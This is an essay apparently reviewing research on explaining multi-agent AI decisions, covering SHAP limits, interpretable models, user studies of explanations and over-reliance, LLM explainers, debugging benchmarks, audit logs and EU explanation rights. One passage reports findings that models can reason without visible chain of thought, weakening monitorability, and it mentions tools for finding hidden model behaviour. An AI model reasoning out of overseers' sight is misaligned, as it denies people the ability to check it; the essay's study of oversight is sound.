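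The theorem is a worst-case result, so SHAP may do better on a particular network. It doesn't apply to simple linear models, and for very small changes the slope of the output gives the right answer. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, and SHAP was close to chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the input mattered locally at all. They suggest instead changing the input many times and running the model, which is the kind of direct test that FAX uses.

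*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs that vary together can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose the engineers train the junction policy twice, and both versions perform equally well on the logged traffic, but one relies on battery and the other on which side a robot comes from. A ranking that is faithful to each version has to change when the engineers switch versions, so one that stays the same must either misdescribe a version or leave the two inputs unranked.

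### The case for readable systems

Engineers could avoid these limits by using a decision rule that people can read, so that no after-the-fact explanation is needed. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should, at least where mistakes are serious.

Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, nobody would need the original, so an explanation used alongside the original must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users generally can't tell which cases. Engineers also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

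Even an explanation that closely matches a system's outputs may give the wrong reason for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The battery rule also fits the junction log because of a correlation. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

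Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate on data with meaningful inputs, an objection most engineers would raise. A three-rule model using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on fixed data, and being able to read the model helped Rudin's team find errors in the data. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes uses where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require companies to report how well readable models perform.

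There is a little evidence that this could work for several agents. In the antenna network studied by Terra and colleagues, simple rules that ran in place of the trained agents earned only about 2% less reward. An operator might accept that loss in exchange for rules that engineers can read. The warehouse company could likewise measure how much throughput it would lose by using the best readable priority rule.

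But even if people can read each agent's rules, they may not understand how the agents will behave together. The right-hand rule is one sentence long, yet someone could read it without realizing that four robots following it can block a junction. Rudin's examples mostly involve one prediction about one person. With several agents, engineers would still have to simulate how the rules interact, and an operator might still want an explanation of any resulting jam.

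The claim that an explanation must be wrong somewhere applies only to a surrogate meant to imitate the whole policy. An explanation such as "Robot 7 waited because the repair step made it wait" doesn't imitate the policy, so it can be completely true while leaving out most of the planner.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how a decision was actually made. It points out that patients rely on doctors' explanations, which often don't match the process that led to their judgments, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. The paper cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when it highlighted parts of the X-ray. It acknowledges that other studies found no benefit or even harm,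 and argues that explanations are one tool among several.

A readable model may also be less clear than it looks. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes a study of two public-policy problems in which people did not necessarily find readable models easier to explain than black boxes. People can read any single branch of a decision tree with hundreds of branches, but few could say what the whole tree does.

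Engineers can also measure how much of a black-box model's behavior an explanation captures. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turn explanations of models of tabular data into predictors, then check how well these reproduce the original model's output on new data. For SHAP, they average the scores for similar values of each input and add up the averages. Across 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, the best explanation method depended on whether the inputs varied together, and SHAP led on real data where they did. The test measures how informative an explanation is, but not whether people can understand it.

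Rudin's argument seems strongest for the ranking network, the part of the warehouse system that nobody can read. The planner's collision checks and the repair step are already ordinary code, so a language model that reports what they did is closer to a translator than to a second model.

### Is a useful explanation enough?

Zhang and colleagues, who use surrogate trees to explain the rescue team, accept that no post-hoc method guarantees the real reason for a decision. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, and that how faithful it must be depends on the audience and the purpose. People explain the behaviour of pets and other people with rough mental models, which help them plan even when the details are wrong.

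This is a reasonable answer for some purposes. An operator who wants to know which robot will stop at the next junction can use either rule as long as the chargers aren't moved, but an engineer deciding where to put new chargers needs the correct one. People often ask for an explanation because they want to change something, and the change may remove the correlation that made a wrong explanation useful. Herrewijnen and colleagues, writing about language models that explain their own answers, argue similarly that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

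Users also judge usefulness leniently. In follow-up interviews, some of Zhang and colleagues' participants recognised that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still rated it as equally helpful or better, reasoning that it could have been true of another agent.

It helps to separate the different things an explainer might do well. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes three claims that researchers tend to run together. Wang's subject is human decisions, but the distinction carries over to the junction:

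| Claim about the explainer | Evidence that supports it | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: it captures what the agent will choose | Correct predictions in new cases | The text lets a reader predict who waits |
| Rationale: it gives a plausible account of the choice | Ratings from readers or experts | Operators find the battery rule sensible |
| Explanation: its account tracks what produced the choice | Tests that would fail if the account were wrong | Changing the batteries changes who crosses, as the text implies |

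The battery rule earns credit for prediction and rationale in normal traffic but fails the test for explanation. Doing well on prediction and rationale doesn't guarantee an explanation because, as Wang points out, a system could predict choices accurately and then give persuasive reasons for them without identifying why the agents made them.

Wang wants researchers to meet four requirements before they claim an explanation. They should say exactly what the explanation is about, such as a rule, a goal or the use of some piece of information. They should show that a weaker system, such as a narrator that knows only the outcome, would do worse on the same test. They should choose evidence that bears on the particular claim. And they should limit the conclusion to the tasks and conditions they tested.

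Wang does not object to useful text as long as nobody calls it an explanation in this stronger sense. Zhang and colleagues' reply is compatible with that position, and their experiments support a stronger claim than they make in the reply. They wrote the rescue agents' strategies themselves, so they could compare each explanation with the true reason. Wang recommends tests on agents with a known mechanism as one form of evidence. The results support a claim about explanation for those agents and that game. Zhang and colleagues have less evidence for trained networks, whose true strategies nobody knows.

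In practice, the warehouse could label each statement according to the evidence behind it. A log is enough to support "Robot 7 usually waits for robots from the east", but the claim "Robot 7 waited because robot 12 was on its right" needs an intervention, and the operator should know whether anyone has run it.

### An explainer that nobody can fully read

Using a language model to explain a system that people can't read adds a second system they can't read. If an operator asks twice why robot 7 waited, she may get the battery rule the first time and the right-hand rule the second, although the robots and the log haven't changed. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even models with similar accuracy can give substantially different explanations for their decisions. A vendor's update to the language model could therefore change the explanations the warehouse gets.

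Asking the model the same question repeatedly reveals some of this variation. If 20 answers disagree, the evidence probably doesn't settle the question, or the model isn't using it consistently. But 20 matching answers may only mean that the model made the same assumption each time about how sensible robots behave.

An engineer cannot fully check the explainer by reading its *chain of thought*, the working that many language models write before they answer, because that working is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer. It may also be getting less informative. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the researchers expected, according to the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends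 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

The institute measured how much a model can do without writing anything down. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, with no written working. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. The institute was testing models for oversight in general, not as explainers of robots. But choosing between two rules for a junction takes much less than 40 minutes of thought, so a current model could easily make that choice without writing any of its reasoning down.

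Engineers can still check the explainer from the outside by changing the evidence it receives and seeing whether its explanation changes as it should. These checks have the same limits as checks of the junction policy. If the explainer passes 300 random checks, it probably makes that kind of error less than 1% of the time, on questions like those in the checks and for the version tested. Asking another language model why the first one chose the battery rule would produce another after-the-fact explanation.

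## Do people understand the system better?

An operator who reads why robot 7 gave way may find the explanation helpful. She may also get better at predicting which robot will stop at the next junction, or at deciding when to override the planner. In recent experiments, people liked some explanations that did not help them predict, and explanations that made people follow good advice could also make them follow bad advice. Yet papers often treat evidence that people find explanations helpful, predict better or decide better as evidence for all three.

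### Predicting the next move

The most relevant evidence is a 2025 participant study by Zhang and colleagues, which used their simulated rescue team. Twenty-nine people, mainly university students, watched animations of the medic and the engineer without knowing which strategy the agents followed. Each person predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation, marked anything in it that looked false, and predicted again. A language model wrote some of the explanations from the path through the surrogate tree and others from samples of the agent's past behaviour. The rest were either template sentences listing the tree's tests or explanations written by a human expert.

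People predicted significantly better with the tree-path explanations than with the sample-based ones, the templates or no explanation. The paper reports each advantage as an *odds ratio*. If *p* is the chance of a correct prediction, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). If people were right half the time without an explanation (odds of 1), an odds ratio of 4 would mean they were right 80% of the time with one, and a ratio of 14 would mean about 93%.

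Unfortunately, the paper's main text and its appendix disagree about which ratio belongs to which comparison:

| Tree-path explanations compared with | Odds ratio, main text | Odds ratio, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Explanations from samples of past behaviour | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Template sentences | 18.1 | 4.0 |

This affects whether a bad explanation is worse than none. If the main text is right, dividing 4.0 by 14.2 suggests that the sample-based explanations cut people's odds of a correct prediction to about 0.28 of what they were with no explanation. If the appendix is right, the figure is about 0.78, which may be no real effect. (Both figures are rough, because the analysis also adjusts for other variables.)

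The standard errors are slight evidence for the appendix's version. People made a prediction without an explanation before each prediction with one, so the study has about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any single kind of explanation. The comparison with no explanation should therefore have the smallest standard error, and the ratio with the smallest standard error is 14.2.

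In both versions, the tree-path explanations did better than the two other automatic kinds. Readers of all three kinds got a second attempt at each prediction, so the second attempt alone can't explain the advantage.

The tree-path explanations did not differ significantly from the human expert's, but this is weak evidence that they were equally good. The two kinds led to different results in only 16 matched cases, and the reported *p*-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6.

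Yang and colleagues report that people also predicted decisions more accurately and with less mental effort when they read texts from their trained explainer, though only on mathematics questions.

### Liking an explanation and spotting its mistakes

Participants in the rescue study also rated which of two explanations was more helpful. They clearly preferred the tree-path explanations to the templates, but showed no significant preference for tree-path over sample-based explanations, even though they predicted much worse with the sample-based ones. They also preferred the human expert's explanations to the tree-path ones, although their predictions did not differ significantly between the two. A company that chose its explainer by asking operators which text they found helpful could therefore easily pick one that doesn't help them predict what the robots will do.

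The 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues did not establish whether people missed hallucinations or simply didn't mind them. In the later study, people marked errors, but the passages they marked had no significant relationship to the real hallucinations. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 10, which is too wide to rule out some ability to spot them. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations is therefore stronger than the data support. Designers still have good reason not to depend on readers to catch mistakes.

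Follow-up questions may not solve this problem. In a pilot with five people, Zhang and colleagues found that participants valued asking questions mostly when the agent acted suboptimally. When the action matched their expectations, the first explanation was enough for most. An operator who reads a sensible but false reason for robot 7's wait would probably not ask anything more.

Expertise seems to help somewhat. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared template answers with a GPT model's answers to 20 users' questions about a loan decision or a diabetes prediction. Each decision came from a single predictor, not a team of agents. Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5.

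| Rating | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP answers only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Both groups found the language model more useful. The experts rated it less accurate, whereas the laypeople's accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. The SHAP answers were the worst because the designers had flipped a chart's axis to make it easier for users to read. Although this was explained in the prompt, the language model sometimes read the axis the usual way and reported an effect backwards. Laypeople still preferred its SHAP answers to the templates.

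The study was small, and some participants could not see the SHAP charts because of a technical fault. The raters also barely agreed about factual correctness. Even among the three most consistent raters in each group, agreement was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for laypeople, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts' average ratings suggest that the language model made real mistakes, but one expert's rating would be a poor check of whether a particular answer was correct.

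Some explanations are misleading even though everything in them is true. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) gives the example of a service that recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people with similar tastes liked it. The user reads that the film, like their favourites, is an action film about a spy. This is true, but the system didn't use the film's content to choose it. The user can't discover this by reading the explanation more carefully, and neither could an operator who reads that robot 12 came from the more crowded aisle.

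### A language model against templates

Fouilhé and colleagues measured task performance, which is harder to influence with pleasant wording. They recruited 131 laypeople online and randomly assigned 66 to the language-model interface and 65 to a template interface with fixed questions. Everyone had 15 minutes to choose activities for a family's afternoon. Each activity was worth one to three points, the best possible plan scored 27, and participants earned a bonus of up to £5 depending on their score. Neither the planner nor the language model had access to the point values, so neither could supply the best plan.

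| Outcome | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 points | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

Scores and times did not differ significantly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores, calculated from the reported spread, runs from about 1.2 points in favour of the templates to 1.8 in favour of the language model, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely. But people with the language model gave significantly higher ratings on two questionnaire items about how much the explanations had helped them.

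The language model's users also asked half as many questions, but the model could turn one question, such as whether any other activity would fit, into many queries to the program that finds conflicts. Their questions led to an average of 41.7 queries each. They therefore had more computed evidence behind their answers than you would expect from the number of questions, but they didn't make better plans.

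Among people with the language model, those who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), and there was no such pattern with the templates. The language model may benefit people who use it actively, as Fouilhé and colleagues suggest, or more motivated people may both ask more questions and plan more carefully. The study had no group without explanations, because earlier work had found that explanations of conflicts between goals were better than none. It tested only one planning problem, and professional planners might ask questions that a template can't handle.

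### Following the system only when it is right

Let *a* be the share of decisions that a system gets right, *f* the rate at which people follow it when it is right, and *o* the rate at which they override it when it is wrong. If each choice has only two options, the share of correct final decisions is

*a* · *f* + (1 − *a*) · *o*

When *a* is high, an explanation can improve this total simply by making people agree more often. To show that people can better tell good decisions from bad ones, a study has to report *f* and *o* separately.

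*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. An AI system advised them based on photos and technical specifications, and it was right 75% of the time. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations, up from 69.9% without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference.

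Explanations therefore made the final decisions somewhat more accurate. But their effect on people's willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so there is no good evidence that people became better at spotting errors. In all four versions of the experiment, people made 62% to 67% of decisions correctly, whereas they would have reached 75% by always following the AI.

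Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from the photos alone and from the specifications alone. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two conclusions agreed, so agreement was not evidence of accuracy. Participants still relied on the advice more when they could see that the two agreed. They followed correct advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, but overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. Seeing the two disagree had almost no effect.

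At 75% accuracy, the formula gives a net gain of 3.8 percentage points from showing agreement (0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5). If people reacted the same way to a system that was right half the time, they would lose about 1.7 points. The break-even accuracy is about 58%. In the warehouse, the surrogate tree learned from the log, so agreement between the two adds very little evidence, but an operator who sees both point to the crowded aisle might take this as confirmation.

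*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on factual questions in which explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers. The 308 participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. This is indirect evidence about explainers of multi-agent systems, because the explanations argued that an answer was true and did not describe how another system had reached it.

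| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Wrong answers got more agreement than right ones in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

People could not tell from the explanations which answers were correct. Without links, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For right answers without links, the share who said they probably would fell from 71.4% to 28.2%.

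Other studies are more favourable to explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the findings as conflicting, because explanations helped people use AI support more efficiently in some experiments but increased over-reliance in others. A meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations did not improve it further on average.

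### What might reduce over-reliance

Links were the most promising remedy in the chatbot experiment. Without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. But people who saw both links and an explanation agreed with 76.9% of wrong answers, almost as many as people who saw neither. Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Adding links under a persuasive explanation may therefore help little.

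Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, though, and an explanation can be wrong about why robot 7 waited and still be consistent.

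An explainer could give the operator a similar warning when the evidence is uncertain or when its repeated answers disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that explaining uncertainty may reduce over-reliance by drawing attention to inconsistencies. But in the used-car experiment, people who saw the system's two conclusions disagree did not act on the disagreement. Mishra and colleagues point out that nothing on the screen told participants what the disagreement meant, and they recommend stating how it affects the system's reliability.

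Researchers have also tried designs that make advice harder to accept without thinking. According to Mishra and colleagues, these designs have reduced over-reliance but required more effort from users. In another study they cite, people who gave their own opinion on each part of a decision and discussed any conflicts with the system relied on it more appropriately than people given conventional explanations.

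A warehouse could go further and let the operator test the explanation, for example with a button that reruns the junction without robot 12. None of the participant studies described here tried this. A fair experiment would give the button to half the operators and make some of the explanations wrong on purpose. Without the wrong explanations, researchers could mistake blind trust for understanding, as in the *Diplomacy* study by Orner and colleagues.

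### Can a language model replace the participants?

Human studies are slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to judge explanations instead. The rescue study allows a rough comparison between the model's judgments and people's. GPT-4o usually ranked the tree-path explanations above the sample-based ones, while people found the two about equally helpful. If Zhang and colleagues had used only GPT-4o, they would have correctly picked the explanations that help people predict, but they would not have learned that people find the less useful kind about as helpful.

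The comparison isn't entirely fair to the participants. GPT-4o had the true facts and ranked the explanations on a specific criterion such as correctness, while people saw only an animation and said which text they found more helpful. A judge with the facts can check correctness better than most readers, but it isn't imitating them.

Language models can also act as readers and predict the agent's next move from an explanation. The results then depend on which model is used, as the FAX scores did, and they don't measure how often a person would predict correctly from the same text.

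Feustel and colleagues suggest calibrating language-model judges against high-quality human ratings. This might work for usefulness, on which their most consistent raters agreed moderately well (0.56 for experts and 0.42 for laypeople), but it would not work for factual correctness, on which there was almost no agreement. Agents with known rules, like those in the rescue experiments, provide a better check of factual correctness.

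Over-reliance is the hardest result to measure without people, because it depends on whether an operator opens the link, how much time she has, and whether two agreeing sources reassure her. Researchers could trust a language-model judge to predict these things only after comparing its predictions with what operators do, and none of the studies described here made that comparison.

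## Are such explanations good enough for repairs, audits and legal appeals?

An engineer repairing a robot can use an explanation that may be wrong, because she can make the change it suggests and see whether the robot works better. An auditor has to judge an explanation of a past decision, so she needs records to check it against. Someone appealing a decision needs the reasons that actually produced it, in words she can understand and use.

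### Repairing a faulty agent

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnár and Towers (2025) distinguish debugging an agent from working alongside it. Their measures for debugging mainly test how well and how quickly people can predict what the agent will do. But an engineer might correctly predict that robot 7 will jam the junction every afternoon and still not know what to change.

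*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging explanation methods by the repairs they lead to. Its benchmark, EvalXRL, gives a developer a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, then measures how well the repaired agent performs. The developer is a language model that writes code, which costs far less than recruiting engineers. The model can read the source code, retrain the agent and use the explanation method repeatedly, so it can test one guess after another.

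Some of the planned faults are ordinary mistakes in settings. In one, the agent collects treasure on a small grid, but each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 that is five steps away should count as about 9.5, but this agent values it at about 0.02 and takes a treasure worth 1 next to it. Other faults, such as training a cooling system on summer weather and then using it in winter, involve no error in the code.

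The repair score is the share of the lost performance that the developer recovers:

score = (*P*repaired − *P*broken) / (*P*healthy − *P*broken)

Suppose a warehouse normally ships 200 orders an hour and a fault cuts this to 120. A developer who gets it back to 180 has recovered 60 of the 80 lost orders, which scores 0.75. If the same developer reaches only 160 using an explainer, the score is 0.5, and the explainer has made the repair worse.

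EvalXRL includes two controls to reveal such effects. In one, the developer has no explanation method, and in the other, called the cheat oracle, it receives a plain description of the fault. Each method's main result is its gain over the first control. Rachum and colleagues expect at least one method to do harm for at least one fault, probably by reporting something true that didn't cause the problem, like the crowded aisle in the warehouse.

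EvalXRL presents a design without results and leaves the pilot to a follow-up paper that doesn't seem to have appeared yet. AXIS, the driving explainer, is among the first methods it plans to test (Gyevnár worked on both AXIS and EvalXRL). The results won't settle how much explanations help human engineers, who read differently from a language model. None of the planned faults is a failure of coordination between agents that work well individually, although one of the test environments is a network of several traffic lights.

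Most earlier evidence comes from studies in which people looked for faults in a single game-playing agent. Rachum and colleagues describe an experiment by Olson and colleagues (2021), who hid the position of the player's ship from an agent that played *Space Invaders*. After non-experts saw altered game scenes that would have changed the agent's action, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. Amitai and colleagues (2024) found that people identified faulty behaviour better when they could query an agent through an interactive tool. However, people who watched a fixed set of highlights made more correct first guesses. The tool helped only once its users began checking their guesses.

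Finding a fault is also only part of a repair. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests tools for finding hidden behaviour in language models, reports that tools that score well on their own often fail to help an AI investigator that uses them. For now, an engineer can reasonably treat a generated explanation as a suggestion about where to look first, provided she tests the repaired system as thoroughly as she would have without it.

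### What an auditor needs to see

An Austrian credit case shows that a written explanation can contradict the decision it describes. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information was false, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

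The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the woman should receive her personal data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her verify this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. She could not have checked the formula from her own score alone, because many formulas can produce the same score.

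That case involved a single scoring system. For the warehouse, an auditor would need at least the following:

| What the company stores | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Decision log: what each robot observed, every robot's action, the ranking, any waits from the repair step and the state of the random-number generator | What happened, and whether a replay reproduces it |
| Exact versions of the ranking network, planner and simulator | Whether a later test runs the system that made the decision |
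| The explainer's version, instructions, evidence and full output | Whether a change in the explanation comes from the robots or from the explainer |
| Every query to the simulator, with its result | Whether the explainer ignored results that contradicted its account |
| A link from each sentence to the evidence for it | Which statements rest on a log or test, and which the language model added |

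Suppose the explanation of robot 7's wait has four sentences. The links let an auditor treat each one separately:

| Sentence | Linked evidence | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| "Robot 7 waited for four seconds." | Decision log | Correct |
| "Robot 12 had a higher rank." | Ranking in the log | Correct |
| "Robot 7 waited because of its lower rank." | None, and the log shows that the repair step inserted the wait | Wrong |
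| "This kept the junction clear for an urgent order." | None | Unsupported |

Without the records, all four sentences would look equally reliable. A language model wrote the text after the decision and could have written something different from the same log, so the text is not a record of the decision. Keeping only the text would preserve what the company told the operator, which an auditor may also want to know, but not what the planner did.

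The planner should write the log when it makes each decision, in storage that the explainer can't change. Where possible, a program should link the explanation's sentences to log entries, since a language model might cite an entry that doesn't support its sentence. The power-grid assistant of Mylonas and colleagues already does something similar for numbers. The company has to save the language model's output because vendors withdraw old models, and it can't count on generating the same output again.

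With complete records, an auditor could run the stored network on situations she chooses, which she can't do with a paragraph of text. Even then, the records wouldn't explain the network's ranking.

### Who has a right to an explanation?

Most people who read about robots 7 and 12 have no legal right to an explanation under the two European laws that matter most here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose personal data a company processes. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises the decision. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision.

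Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In an Austrian case, the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the system's complexity is no excuse for not explaining it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because the explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. For profiling like that in the Austrian case, the Court said a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

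A company might use agents to schedule its warehouse workers. One forecasts orders, another scores each worker's reliability, and a third assigns the shifts. A worker might then get no shifts for a month without anyone having reviewed the decision. Losing a month's pay would probably count as a significant effect.

The scoring agent's output may count as an automated decision even though another agent assigned the shifts. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. The Court did not decide whether the same applies to two agents inside one company, so extending the judgment to them is an interpretation.

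Whether a language model's account could satisfy Article 15 is also a matter of interpretation, because the 2025 judgment doesn't discuss language models or systems with several agents. It doesn't specify who or what must write the explanation, and language models are good at being concise and intelligible. The difficulty is that the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied". If the worker is told that her reliability score was too low when the real cause was a low forecast of orders, the explanation fails, however clear it is. An account based on a surrogate is also doubtful, since it describes a different model's procedure.

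The best explanation is probably a counterfactual from rerunning the real system, such as "with a score of 80 instead of 70, you would have had six shifts". All three agents have to run again, because changing one worker's score changes what is left for everyone else. The answer holds only for the orders and other workers in the month that was rerun. A worker who raises her score to 80 could still get no shifts in a later month if her colleagues raise theirs too.

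A full explanation might reveal those colleagues' scores. The CJEU ruled that a company which believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't replace that decision with a general rule against access to trade secrets. The company in the example would therefore need a short account for the worker and detailed records for the authority. If it had stored only the text, it could not produce those records later.

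The European Commission has proposed rewriting parts of the GDPR, including Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights organisation EDRi, found that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to that article. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow.

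### The right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that people make with the help of AI, which GDPR Article 22 generally does not. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies to decisions based on the output of most systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III). A person has a right to an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, unless another EU law already gives her this right.

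The list includes systems used in employment, so Article 86 might cover the shift example if a manager approved the schedule. But the article excludes the list's entry on critical infrastructure, which includes safety components in road traffic and electricity supply. Many of the multi-agent systems that researchers want to explain are in those two fields.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. It didn't postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But because Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, it may have little effect until the classification rules apply. The regulation also exempts systems on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly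 afterwards, with a 2030 deadline for those intended for public authorities. This suggests that few people can use Article 86 yet, although this too is an interpretation.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, argues that the CJEU's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86 of the AI Act. BEUC also wants explanations to include enough information for people to recognise a breach of the Act, and asks for official guidelines. If courts agree, a fluent summary of the main factors would often not be enough.

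When a manager takes part in the decision, an explainer with access only to the agents' logs can't give a full account, because the logs don't show whether she followed the schedule, changed it or approved it unread. If she read the explainer's text before approving the schedule, that text may have influenced her decision. The explanation to the worker should then mention the text, and the records should include the version she saw.

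### When people need a guarantee

Explanations usually come after the robots have moved, so they can't prevent an accident. Where a mistake could injure someone, the company needs assurance of safety that doesn't depend on anyone reading and believing an explanation.

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has a property in every situation that a stated model allows. A common method is to show that the property holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. For example, suppose a robot may enter a floor square only after reserving it, only one robot can reserve a square at a time, and a robot keeps its reservation until it has left. If no two robots start on the same square, no two will ever share one. The proof works for any number of robots and any ranking the network produces, without anyone having to understand the network. It also covers the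 rare meetings that 300 random tests would probably miss.

Such a proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove. A proof that robots never collide, for example, doesn't rule out four robots waiting for one another forever under the right-hand rule. Engineers would need a separate proof that every waiting robot eventually moves. That second proof may depend on how the priorities work, and it could be much harder if the system uses a trained network. The collision proof also assumes that robots report their positions correctly and stop when they should.

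*Run-time limits* check each action just before a robot carries it out. A small program might cap the speed near people, or stop a robot that is about to enter an occupied square. Engineers can use them with a network that is too complicated to verify, but they need a safe action to substitute. Stopping is usually safe for one robot, but it can block a corridor for the others. The program may also have to check the robots' moves together, because two moves that are each allowed can still cause a collision. The decision log should record every intervention, or the explainer will probably attribute it to the policy.

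Neither method helps the worker who got no shifts, since a proof that robots can't collide is irrelevant to how the agents treated her. A person with the power to change such decisions may be more useful to her than a better explainer. A readable scoring rule of the kind Rudin recommends would let the company show her the reason directly.
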